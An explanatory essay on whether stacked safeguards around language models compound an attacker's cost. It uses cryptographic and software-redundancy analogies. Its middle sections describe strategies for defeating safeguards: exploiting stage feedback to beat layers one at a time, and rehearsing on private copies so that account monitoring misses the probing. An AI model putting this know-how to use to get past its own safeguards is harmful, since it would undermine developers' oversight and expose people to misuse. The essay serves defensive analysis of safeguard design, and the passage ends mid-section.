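# Whether Layered AI Safeguards Multiply the Cost of an Attack

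## The layers around a deployed model and the claim made for them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions on almost any subject, and some answers could help a person do serious harm, such as culturing a dangerous virus or breaking into a power grid's control system. Developers therefore put safeguards around their models. A user who tries to get past these safeguards to a harmful answer is attempting a jailbreak. No safeguard in use stops every jailbreak, so developers run several at once. Each mechanism that can stop a harmful exchange is called a layer, and all the layers around one model, treated as a single system, are called its stack.

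The usual argument for stacking layers is that an attacker must beat all of them, so the difficulties multiply. Whether this is true now matters a good deal. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company still judged the model fit for release because of its safeguards.

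### One request through the stack

Suppose a bakery runs a customer assistant on a commercial model and forbids it to explain how to make lemon cake. This ban stands in for real bans on weapons and computer intrusion. A user asks the assistant about lemon cake.

The bakery's software first places a system prompt ahead of the question. This is text in which the operator tells the model what it is for and what it must not do. The system prompt doesn't check anything itself. The guarded model reads it together with the user's message, and it works only to the extent that the model ranks the operator's words above the user's. Developers train models to keep that ranking, with some success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.99 percent on the company's automated tests of users trying to override higher-ranking instructions. Keeping the prompt secret adds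 little protection. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, warn that anyone who tries hard enough will read the prompt, so nothing critical to security should depend on keeping it hidden.

An input classifier then checks the question. This is a model, usually separate from the one it protects, whose only job is to label a request as allowed or forbidden. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its version Constitutional Classifiers. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), these are language models that monitor the guarded model's inputs and outputs in real time and block forbidden material. Because they are separate from the guarded model, the company can often adjust them within one to ten days of learning about a weakness. An input classifier can end the exchange before the model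 writes anything, but it has to judge from the request alone.

If the question passes, the guarded model reads it along with the system prompt and the earlier conversation. The developer has trained the model to decline certain requests, so refusal training is part of the guarded model itself. The model can decline outright or answer only the harmless part. OpenAI tested this layer without its production classifiers, on a fixed set of jailbreaks written by other AI models. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3 percent of the high-risk biology prompts, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the jailbreaks were written to beat earlier GPT models.

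Activation classifiers are only partly separate from the model they guard, because they read the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. When the pattern in those numbers suggests that harmful text is coming, OpenAI's system pauses delivery of the answer until another check clears or blocks it. The patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI trains new classifiers for each one.

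An output classifier examines the model's answer and can withhold it or cut it off partway. Even if the question looked innocent, an answer that helps an attacker has to contain the harmful information. Like the input classifier, the output classifier is normally a separate model. OpenAI uses two models to save computation. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Whatever it flags goes to a slower model that reasons about the response, places it in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

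Account monitoring covers many conversations together, over days or weeks, but it cannot take back an answer the user already has. Anthropic runs classifiers offline for this monitoring, and they can outperform its real-time classifiers because they don't have the same limits on delay and computation. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. The company can then suspend or ban the user, or switch the account to a setting where the model refuses a wider range of requests.

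Some of these layers share a mechanism. The system prompt and refusal training both depend on the guarded model's own behavior, so Darapaneni and colleagues group them as one "model-level" layer. An attacker who gets the model to ignore its refusal training may well get it to ignore the system prompt too.

### How to score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets a harmful answer within a stated budget. Say a tester has 100 questions about forbidden cakes and may try each one ten times. If 15 of the questions end in a recipe, the attack success rate is 15 percent at ten attempts per question. Each rate applies only to its stated budget. OpenAI, for instance, reports resistance to its most flexible test attackers as a curve over the number of attempts, and with a budget of *n* attempts the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help on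 any of the *n*. Han (2026) points out in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* that, for a stack of safeguards, the rate also doesn't show which layer stopped a failed attempt, so a developer can't use it to decide which layer to strengthen.

An adaptive attacker knows or learns the defense and changes the attack to suit it. For example, an attacker who notices that refusals arrive before the assistant starts writing may infer that a filter is blocking the question, and change the next attempt to get past that filter. A fixed list of old jailbreaks doesn't adapt, so a stack of safeguards can score well against it and still do badly against an adaptive attacker.

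A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. For example, a way of asking that yields the lemon cake recipe is universal for cakes if it also yields nearly every other cake recipe on the bakery's forbidden list with no further work. Anthropic concentrates on jailbreaks that also preserve the model's full ability, because it expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of the current kind, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. Neither company promises that its layered safeguards are impossible to break.

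### Defense in depth

Defense in depth means using several layers so that one can stop what another misses, and the idea is much older than language models. Nuclear plants combine reliable normal operation with surveillance systems and emergency plans for when normal operation fails. The standard analogy comes from the safety researcher James Reason, who compared protections against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which represent the conditions under which that protection fails. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

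Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, contrast this with the hope of finding one extremely dependable safety technique, a hope they think is misplaced. The people who write safety code and the physical devices that run it are both fallible, so no technique can be made arbitrarily reliable. They argue that a single technique is unlikely to give enough protection when the possible harm is catastrophic.

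The large developers have taken the same view. Anthropic's deployment standard for models that might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons requires defense in depth. The company reported in May 2025 on how it meets the standard, and it still uses protections of that level. It gave Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the same protections as the model before it, and then deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5's chemical and biological protections. OpenAI says its approach to Astra layers model refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of threats. It extends the reasoning to harmful actions that a model might take unprompted, for which its *Safety overview* (2026) treats the model's own training as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. The evidence for Google DeepMind is older and secondhand. Dung and Mai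 cite the company's 2025 paper on technical safety, which explicitly appeals to defense in depth against misuse. *STACK*, by McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), lists Google DeepMind among the developers that had pledged to deploy defenses like Anthropic's.

The appeal of the idea is easiest to see in numbers. Dung and Mai start from one safety technique that fails one time in a hundred. Replace it with ten techniques that are each ten times worse, failing one time in ten. If the failures are independent, and disaster requires all ten at once, the chance of disaster is

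0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 (ten times) = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. Ten poor layers beat one good layer by a factor of a hundred million. Now suppose instead that the failures are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do. The chance of disaster is then one in ten. The nine extra layers have bought nothing, and the developer would have done better with the single technique it started from. Dung and Mai wrote about methods for making AI systems safe in general, but the arithmetic is the same for filters on a chatbot.

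### Three claims that travel together

People who argue for layering tend to switch between three claims of very different strength, and they often treat evidence for the weakest claim as evidence for the other two.

The modest claim is that a second layer helps at all. Write A for the event that the first layer fails on some attempt and B for the event that the second fails on it. The attempt gets through with probability

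P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and the second layer helps whenever P(B given A) is below one. It only has to stop something that the first layer missed. Layers often clear this bar. McKenzie and colleagues built a pipeline with classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, and in their initial tests it brought the attack success rate down to zero on a set of requests for catastrophic misuse, though the same team then broke the pipeline with an attack aimed at its separate stages. But a layer can also add almost nothing. Darapaneni and colleagues work through the case of a malicious instruction hidden in a document that the assistant retrieves. In their example the model alone lets through 80 percent of such attacks. With an input classifier added the figure is 76 percent, because the classifier examines the user's question and the instruction is somewhere else.

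The claim that failure probabilities multiply is much stronger. It requires P(B given A) to equal P(B), meaning that the second layer is just as likely to stop attacks that beat the first as it is to stop any others. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, the model refuses 60 percent of attacks typed directly by the user, the input classifier catches 70 percent and the output filter catches 50 percent. The model alone lets through 40 percent of these attacks. If the layers fail independently, all three together let through 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6 percent. These rates are illustrative inputs to a simulation, not measurements of a real product. Darapaneni and colleagues also list conditions under which the product rule fails, such as when layers are built from the same family of models and the same input can fool them all.

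The strongest claim is that each added layer multiplies the attacker's cost of achieving a first success. This is the claim that matters for a universal jailbreak, because an attacker who finds one can reuse it until the developer fixes the vulnerability. The claim does not follow from multiplying the probabilities that an attempt gets through each layer. Suppose two independent layers each let through one attempt in ten. An attacker who submits attempts blindly will need a hundred on average, compared with ten for a single layer, so the cost does multiply. But if the attacker can solve one layer and keep that solution while working on the next, the total cost may be closer to the sum of the costs of solving each layer separately.

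### The best case for layering

Han, writing in October 2026, argues that defenders have a structural advantage. A successful attack must normally get through every layer, while the defender can make it harder by strengthening any one of them and needs to hold only the layers that an attack must pass. This reverses the familiar complaint that a defender has to be right every time and an attacker only once. Han writes about AI agents, which act through software tools, but the argument does not depend on that.

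The claim is most persuasive when the layers examine different things. To get the lemon cake recipe, a user has to write a question that looks innocent to the input classifier but is clear enough for the model to answer. The answer must then be complete enough to bake from without looking like a recipe to the output classifier. These requirements conflict, so an input that meets all of them may yield a poorer answer. Anthropic found that successful jailbreaks of an earlier version of its classifiers usually drew less detail than a model without safeguards would give, although it acknowledges that much of the shortfall probably arose because testers moved on once an answer reached the passing score.

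Defenders also benefit from time, at least against the attackers developers fear most. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer because it hypothesizes that a real attacker would need repeated, tailored help across many steps. Each further request gives account monitoring another chance to notice the attacker. If monitoring noticed only one successful harmful request in twenty, and its misses were independent, a run of forty such requests would escape notice about 13 percent of the time. The benefit is smaller for shorter runs, and Anthropic accepts that its protection is lower against threats that require only a little guidance.

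An attack that passes the whole stack has also passed its hardest layer, so breaking the stack costs at least as much as breaking that layer alone. Han's asymmetry supports this lower bound, but it counts only the barriers an attacker has to cross. That count can't show whether the costs multiply, which depends on how much of the work done against one layer is still useful against the next.

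## When the cost of passing several layers multiplies and when it only adds

A combination lock with three dials of ten digits each has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. If the lock gives no sign until all three digits are right, a thief may have to try all 1,000. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit, the thief can turn one dial until it clicks, leave it there and move on to the next. That takes at most ten settings per dial, or 30 in all.

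Adding a fourth dial raises the maximum number of settings to try from 1,000 to 10,000 on the silent lock, but only from 30 to 40 on the clicking one. The silent lock's dials compound, meaning that each added dial multiplies the effort needed for the first success. On the clicking lock, each added dial adds only ten settings to the maximum.

Suppose an AI system has three independent layers of safeguards, and each lets through one attempt in 1,000. An attacker who sees only whether the whole attempt worked needs a billion tries on average (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). An attacker who can solve the layers one at a time, and keep each solution while working on the next, needs about 1,000 tries per layer, or 3,000 in total.

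These two attackers would give a developer opposite impressions of the same stack. With 10,000 tries, the blind attacker has about one chance in 100,000 of getting through, while the attacker who works layer by layer has a better than 99 percent chance.

### Between the sum and the product

Most real attacks probably fall somewhere between these extremes. An attacker who changes a request to get past the output classifier may find that the changed request no longer passes the input classifier. Let *r* be the probability that a changed input still passes a layer the attacker has already beaten, and let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the probabilities that an attempt passes each of the three layers. The expected number of tries is

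1/*p*₁ + 1/(*r* × *p*₂) + 1/(*r*² × *p*₃).

The attacker first looks for any input that passes layer one, which takes 1/*p*₁ tries on average. The attacker then changes that input, looking for a version that passes layer two and still passes layer one. The chance that a changed version does both is *r* × *p*₂. Finally, a changed version must pass layer three and still pass the first two, and the chance of that is *r*² × *p*₃.

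With one chance in 1,000 at each layer, the formula gives these results:

- If *r* is 1, the attacker never loses a solution, and the cost is 1,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 tries.
- If *r* is 0.5, the cost is 1,000 + 2,000 + 4,000 = 7,000 tries.
- If *r* is 0.001, the cost is 1,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000,000,000 tries, or about a billion. A changed version is then no more likely to pass a beaten layer than a fresh attempt would be, so the saved solution is worth nothing.

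A fourth layer of the same strength shows how far the layers compound at each value of *r*.

| Chance that a beaten layer stays beaten (*r*) | Expected tries, three layers | Expected tries, four layers | Cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | about 3,300 | about 4,700 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 7,000 | 15,000 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 111,000 | about 1.1 million | 10 |
| 0.01 | about 10 million | about 1 billion | 100 |
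| 0.001 | about 1 billion | about 1 trillion | 1,000 |

Once *r* is well below one, each added layer multiplies the cost by roughly 1/*r*. Making every layer ten times stricter raises the total cost tenfold, but at *r* = 0.5 a further layer still only about doubles it. A developer who wants layers to compound therefore has to make it hard for the attacker to keep earlier solutions.

The number of tries also depends on the order in which the attacker works through the layers. Suppose three layers let through one attempt in 10, one in 100 and one in 10,000, and *r* is 0.5. An attacker who starts with the strictest layer and finishes with the weakest needs 10,000 + 200 + 40 = 10,240 tries. The opposite order takes 10 + 200 + 40,000 = 40,210, because the attacker keeps losing the solutions to the easier layers while searching for one that passes the strictest. The attacker often can't choose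 the order. In a pipeline that stops at the first refusal, the output classifier never judges a request that the input classifier has blocked.

This simplified, illustrative model assumes that every try costs the same, that one value of *r* fits all the layers, that the layers fail independently, and that the attacker knows which layers each try has passed but learns nothing else from a failure. An attacker would do better than the formula predicts if they could see how narrowly an attempt failed or if the layers shared weaknesses, and worse if they lost an account every few dozen tries. A developer would have to measure *r* for a particular stack and method of attack.

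### What decides the case

An attacker gets the low price only if three conditions hold.

The attacker needs stage feedback, like the click of the dial, that shows which layer blocked an attempt. A deployed assistant can give it by accident, for example if the model declines in its own words but a classifier triggers a fixed error message. Without such signs, a request that passed two layers and failed at the last looks the same as one that failed at the start, so the attacker can't tell which attempts are worth keeping. Developers can hide these signs, but this doesn't always bring back the full billion tries, as explained below.

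The attacker also has to be able to combine partial solutions in one input. This is always possible on a lock, because the right digit on one dial doesn't interfere with the right digit on another. But two layers of a chatbot's safeguards can have conflicting requirements, as they do on the lemon cake question. If no wording can meet both, an attacker who has solved each layer separately still can't get past them together. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that inputs that pass layer one are as likely as any others to pass layer two.

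Finally, partial solutions have to survive further changes, and *r* measures how often they do. On a worn lock, turning one dial sometimes knocks the others out of place, so a thief has to keep resetting them even though the full combination exists and the dials still click. Survival is separate from combination because an attacker can repeatedly lose progress on one layer while working on another, even when some input would pass every layer.

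### Practicing on a private copy

An attacker who gets no feedback from the real system may be able to get it by running similar layers on their own computer. There they can see whether each layer blocks each attempt, work out how to get past the layers one by one, and send only the finished input to the real system.

Darapaneni and colleagues warn that AI layers can share weaknesses, so even an inexact copy of a layer can be useful to an attacker. A second lock of the same make, by contrast, wouldn't help the thief, because it would have a different combination.

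If one in ten finished inputs that beat the private copy also beats the real stack, the attacker needs ten finished inputs on average. With *r* = 1, each takes about 3,000 private tries, so the whole attack takes about 30,000 private tries and ten real ones. The developer hid the stage feedback hoping to force a billion tries, but sees only those ten. This estimate assumes that the copy's errors are scattered. If the copy differs from the real stack in some systematic way, any number of prepared inputs could all fail for the same reason.

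Even a partial copy helps the attacker. Say the attacker can reproduce the first two layers exactly but knows nothing about the third, and *r* is 0.5. Finding an input that passes the first two layers takes 3,000 private tries. The attacker then makes changed versions of that input and tests each one privately. One in four still passes both copied layers, and the attacker submits only those. Getting through the last layer takes about 4,000 changed versions, of which 1,000 go to the real system. The losses that *r* represents now happen in private testing, which account monitoring can't detect.

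Search by stages has also worked outside the model, in the attack that McKenzie and colleagues made on their own pipeline.

### Double encryption

Cryptographers have studied a closely related problem since the 1970s, and they can often count the attacker's steps exactly. Their standard example is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the United States government adopted in that decade. DES encrypts text in 64-bit blocks with a secret 56-bit key. An attacker who tries every key has 2⁵⁶ to try, or about 72 quadrillion. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two founders of modern cryptography, argued at the time that this was too few.

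An obvious remedy is to encrypt everything twice with two independent keys, which gives 2⁵⁶ × 2⁵⁶ = 2¹¹² pairs of keys, far too many to test one by one. An attack called meeting in the middle takes much less computation. Merkle (1979) describes it in the thesis chapter *On the Security of Multiple Encryption* and credits it to Diffie and Hellman.

The attacker needs one block of text and its doubly encrypted form. The attacker encrypts the text under every possible first key and stores the 2⁵⁶ results, then decrypts the doubly encrypted form under every possible second key, which gives another 2⁵⁶ results. Encrypting with the correct first key and decrypting with the correct second key produce the same middle value, so the correct pair must appear as a match between the two lists. Making the lists takes 2⁵⁶ + 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ operations. If each key were three decimal digits long, making the lists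 would take 2,000 operations, while testing every pair would take a million.

About 2⁴⁸ wrong key pairs also match by chance, because there are 2¹¹² pairs of keys but only 2⁶⁴ possible middle values. The attacker eliminates them by testing against another block of known text, and Merkle treats this extra work as negligible. *On the Power of Cascade Ciphers*, by Shimon Even and Oded Goldreich, shows more generally that for chains of idealized random ciphers, the amount of known text an attacker needs to single out the keys is the sum of the key lengths. For double DES that is 112 bits, which takes two 64-bit blocks.

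The second encryption still made the attack more expensive, because the attacker has to store the lists. Merkle cites an estimate of about 20 million dollars for a machine that could perform 2⁵⁶ operations in roughly a day. Storing 2⁵⁶ results on magnetic tape would have cost about 60 billion dollars, or 3,000 times as much. He thought this enough to discourage the attack in 1979, but he also warned of the danger of cheaper technology, which weakens a defense that depends on the price of storage.

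The machine that encrypts the messages gives the attacker no stage feedback, since it never outputs the middle value. The attacker doesn't need that feedback, because the design of DES was public and only the keys were secret, so anyone could run each half of the double cipher on an exact private copy. The clicking lock is an imperfect parallel, because testing one half alone doesn't identify its key. The attacker saves work by trying every key for each half separately and then comparing the results. Merkle attributed the weakness to a key that the attacker could split into "two halves which did not interact".

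With a third encryption and three independent keys, the attacker can choose where the two lists meet, but one side will always cover two keys, which have 2¹¹² combinations. Diffie and Hellman suggested triple encryption for this reason, and Merkle judged 2¹¹² operations to be infeasible for at least 50 years. Breaking one, two and three encryptions therefore takes about 2⁵⁶, 2⁵⁷ and 2¹¹² operations. The second layer doubles the work and the third multiplies it by 2⁵⁵, although all three layers are the same cipher. To predict how much work another layer will add, a designer has to know where an attacker could split the stack.

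However, the three keys have to be different. At a 1978 conference, the IBM cryptographer Walter Tuchman proposed a triple encryption that used one key for the outer two steps and another for the middle. Merkle showed that an attacker who can have chosen texts encrypted can break this version in about 2⁵⁶ operations, so reusing a key removes most of the benefit of the third layer. A single guess at the outer key lets the attacker undo both outer steps. The attacker picks each text so that the middle step always starts from the same value, then looks up the middle key in a table prepared in advance. Because the attack requires the system to encrypt up to 2⁵⁶ chosen texts, Merkle presented it as a sign of weakness and not as a practical threat.

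More recent work supports the view that layers of encryption can compound. *Cascade Encryption Revisited* (Gazi and Maurer, 2009) found that longer chains of ciphers improve security, up to a limit, when the ciphers' keys are shorter than their blocks, as in DES.

Even and Goldreich also show the contrast between sum and product in general form, for a chain of *l* random ciphers that each have a *k*-bit key. With high probability the chain can produce 2ˡᵏ different scramblings, yet *l* × 2ᵏ experiments are enough to determine how it behaves. Three ciphers with ten-bit keys can produce about a billion scramblings but need only 3,072 experiments, almost the same figures as for the three AI layers above. Recovering a chain's secret keys is harder than describing how it behaves, though, and triple DES shows how large the difference can be.

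### Joined hashes

An attacker on double encryption saves work by splitting the problem. A result about hash functions shows another way to keep the work of breaking each layer from multiplying, even when the two layers are completely independent.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value, its fingerprint. Two different messages with the same fingerprint form a collision, which a forger can use to swap one document for another. With a 160-bit fingerprint, an attacker who simply tries messages will find a collision after about 2⁸⁰ of them. A designer who wants more protection might compute two unrelated 160-bit hashes and join the results end to end. The same pair of messages must then collide under both hashes, so the natural estimate of the number of attempts needed is 2⁸⁰ × 2⁸⁰ = 2¹⁶⁰. Cryptographers long believed something like this. *Multicollisions in Iterated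 Hash Functions* (Joux, 2004) quotes a reference work suggesting that the security might be near the product of the two.

Joux showed that the attack takes far less work when at least one of the hashes is iterated, meaning it processes a message block by block and carries a running value from each block to the next.

1. The attacker finds two different opening blocks that lead to the same running value. This takes about 2⁸⁰ steps.
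2. From that value, the attacker finds two different second blocks that again lead to a common value, for another 2⁸⁰ steps. Either opening block can go with either second block, so the attacker now has four messages with one fingerprint.
3. The attacker repeats this until there have been 80 rounds. Every round doubles the number of messages, so the attacker ends up with 2⁸⁰ messages that all share a fingerprint, at only 80 times the cost of one collision.
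4. The attacker computes the other hash for these messages. Since 2⁸⁰ messages are enough to expect a collision, two of them probably match there as well.

The attack takes 80 × 2⁸⁰ steps for the iterated hash and roughly 2⁸⁰ for the other hash, about 2⁸⁶ in total. The designer hoped it would take 2¹⁶⁰.

Joux proves that the attack works even if the other hash is a random oracle, an idealized function whose random outputs are unrelated to the iterated hash. Independence between layers is therefore not enough to make costs multiply. The attack works because the iterated hash has so many solutions. After finding 80 collisions, the attacker has an enormous supply of messages that are certain to pass the iterated hash, and can search them for one that also passes the other hash. In the earlier formula, *r* is 1 as long as the attacker stays within that supply.

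If the attacker instead has a fingerprint and wants a message that produces it, the work roughly adds. One 160-bit hash takes about 2¹⁶⁰ steps, and two joined hashes take about 2¹⁶⁰ + 2¹⁶⁰ = 2¹⁶¹, not 2³²⁰. For collisions, each further 160-bit iterated hash does multiply the work, but Joux estimates the factor at about 160, rather than the 2⁸⁰ a designer would have hoped for.

The result applied widely because, as Hoch and Shamir note in *Breaking the ICE*, almost all hash functions then in use were iterated. It did less damage in practice. Joux checked several published schemes that relied on joined hashes or on the difficulty of finding many messages with one fingerprint, and to his surprise each had some feature that blocked the attack. Designers can also repair the weakness directly. In *Design Principles for Iterated Hash Functions*, Lucks (2004) proposes carrying a running value longer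 than the final fingerprint and shows that this measurably improves resistance. Each of those 80 collisions then takes more work to find, so the attacker can no longer easily build up the supply of messages.

### What a chain of ciphers guarantees

Layers may not multiply an attacker's costs, and a chain of ciphers may even be weaker than the strongest cipher in it. Even and Goldreich had published a proof to the contrary, but *Cascade Ciphers* (Maurer and Massey, 1993) showed that the proof holds only for attackers who can't use knowledge of what the messages are likely to say, and that most successful attacks in history relied on such knowledge.

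Their counterexample uses an alphabet of four letters, A, B, C and D, and a sender who only ever writes A or B. The weak cipher always turns A into C and B into D, whatever its key, so it hides nothing. The strong cipher turns A into C or D with equal probability, depending on its key, and turns B into the other one, so it hides this sender's messages perfectly. But it always turns C into A and D into B. If the weak cipher is applied first, A becomes C and then A again, and B becomes D and then B again. The message comes out unencrypted, so the two ciphers together are less secure than the strong one alone.

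Maurer and Massey proved that a chain is at least as hard to break as its first cipher, provided the keys are independent. Giving the attacker every key except the first can't make the chain harder to break, since the attacker could ignore them. With those keys, the attacker can undo every later cipher and has only the first left to break. The extra keys don't help with that, because they are independent of the first key. An attacker who faced the first cipher alone could add the later ciphers using made-up keys.

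This argument requires the keys to be independent. Some ciphers add a secret stream of bits to the message, and encrypting a second time with the same key undoes the first encryption and returns the original text.

The first cipher is special because only it receives the message as the sender wrote it. If the order of the ciphers doesn't affect the result, as with ciphers that add a stream of bits, any of them can count as the first, so the chain is at least as hard to break as its strongest member.

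The same distinction applies to AI safeguards. Two classifiers that each read the same request and either pass it or block it can run in any order, and neither can weaken the other. A component that rewrites text, however, can weaken the layers after it. If the bakery adds a program that tidies up customers' questions before the model reads them, the program might remove the wording that would have made the model refuse. A stack is therefore sure to be at least as hard to beat as its hardest layer only if that layer is as hard to beat inside the stack as it was when the developer tested it alone.

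Merkle concluded from his attacks that chaining a cipher with itself is likely to be much less secure than designing one cipher for the longer key and using every bit of that key repeatedly and in a complex way. Such a design has no separate halves for an attacker to work on. Maurer and Massey were more favorable to layering. No practical cipher had been proven secure, so they advised designers to combine a few ciphers that add a stream of bits to the message, each built on a different principle, because the combination fails only if all the principles fail together. They proved that such a chain is at least as strong as its strongest link, and they considered it a reasonable conjecture that the chain is usually much stronger.

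## Why different layers fail on the same requests

Maurer and Massey could treat the ciphers in a chain as independent when each key was drawn separately and at random. The layers around a language model have no comparable source of independence. Often a single developer builds them all to recognize the same kinds of harm in the same conversations. A request that gets past the input classifier may therefore be more likely than other requests to get past the model's refusal training.

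### What a slight correlation does to strong layers

Suppose two layers judge the same harmful requests. One misses a share *p*₁ of them and the other a share *p*₂. The share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is zero if a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, positive if the layers tend to miss the same requests, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Anyone who multiplies the two failure rates is assuming that ρ is zero.

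In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply this formula to language model safeguards. They add that it is exact only for layers that check the same input in parallel. In a running stack, one layer may alter the text before the next one receives it.

For two equally strong layers, the formula gives these shares of requests that both miss:

| Each layer misses | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
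|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.0109 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000011 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

A correlation of 0.01 raises joint failures by only 9 percent for the weak pair but elevenfold for the strong pair, from one in a million to 11 in a million.

If two layers each miss a share *p* of requests, and their misses have correlation ρ, the second layer misses a request that the first has missed with probability *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). With ρ at 0.01, the correlation raises that probability only from 0.1 to about 0.11 when *p* is 0.1, but from 0.001 to about 0.011 when *p* is 0.001. When *p* is far below ρ, the share that both layers miss is roughly ρ × *p*, so cutting each layer's miss rate tenfold cuts joint failures only about tenfold, instead of the hundredfold that independence would give.

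A correlation this small is also hard to detect. In a test of 100,000 harmful requests, the strong pair would miss 0.1 requests together on average if the layers were independent, and 1.1 if ρ were 0.01. One joint miss would do little to show which is true. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli found the same problem in programs that must almost never fail. They concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

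### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Engineers debated correlated failure in N-version programming long before language models existed. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the teams make unrelated mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams aren't enough. They gave every input a difficulty, which is the proportion of all the programmers who might have taken the job whose programs would fail on that input. If the difficulty of an input is 0.3, two programs picked at random both fail on it with probability 0.3 × 0.3. To get the overall rate of joint failure, one averages this square over all the inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

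joint failure = *p*² + the variance of difficulty,

where *p* is the average failure rate of a single program. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. It measures how unevenly difficulty is spread, so even very reliable programs can be far from independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. Someone picks one of the conditions at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give. The probability is higher because the coins share the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

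The effect can be much larger. Suppose nine in ten of the bakery's forbidden cake questions are plain, and each layer misses 5 percent of those. The rest are oblique, and each layer misses 55 percent. Each layer then misses 10 percent of all the forbidden questions. Two layers both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25 percent of the questions, compared with 1 percent under independence. Three layers all miss about 1.7 percent, compared with 0.1 percent. The layers could have different designers, code and training data, and the result would be the same, because it depends only on oblique questions being hard for every layer.

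Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they worked through distributions that seemed reasonable to them. In one, about 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, reaching that rate takes 17 programs. These counts don't apply to a stack of safeguards, because a vote fails when most programs fail and a stack fails only when every layer does. But they show that hard cases can undo most of the expected benefit even when they are rare and fairly mild.

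### Layers with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one population, so an input that is hard for one team is, on average, just as hard for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and let teams use deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the earlier formula then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two patterns rise and fall together. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Littlewood and Miller found that diverse methods reduce joint failure and, in theory, can make it rarer than it would be if the programs failed independently.

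For example, suppose plain and oblique questions are equally common. The input classifier misses 1 percent of the plain ones and 19 percent of the oblique ones, while the output classifier misses 19 percent of the plain ones and 1 percent of the oblique ones. Each misses 10 percent overall, but together they miss only 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.19 percent of either kind, about a fifth of the 1 percent expected if their overall misses were independent. If both classifiers missed 1 percent of the plain questions and 19 percent of the oblique ones, they would together miss 1.81 percent overall.

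Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this analysis to computer security. They report that in past experiments, systems that combined several separately written programs were on average much more reliable than single programs. Keeping design teams apart therefore helps, but at best it makes the systems' failures independent, and designers shouldn't expect even that, because the finished systems still receive the same inputs. Requiring teams to use different algorithms can do better. Designers can go further by choosing each layer to be especially strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others, which Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity. A designer who buys the two best intrusion detectors may therefore end up with a worse pair than one who accepts a slightly weaker detector with different blind spots.

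This has worked in at least one experiment, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, in which a combination of different procedures for finding software faults did better than it would have if the procedures had missed faults independently. The approach is difficult to apply because a designer has to know what each layer misses before choosing another to pair with it.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

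In 1986 John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the two universities each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

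Knight and Leveson ran each program on 200 random test cases before accepting it. They used a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Then they ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

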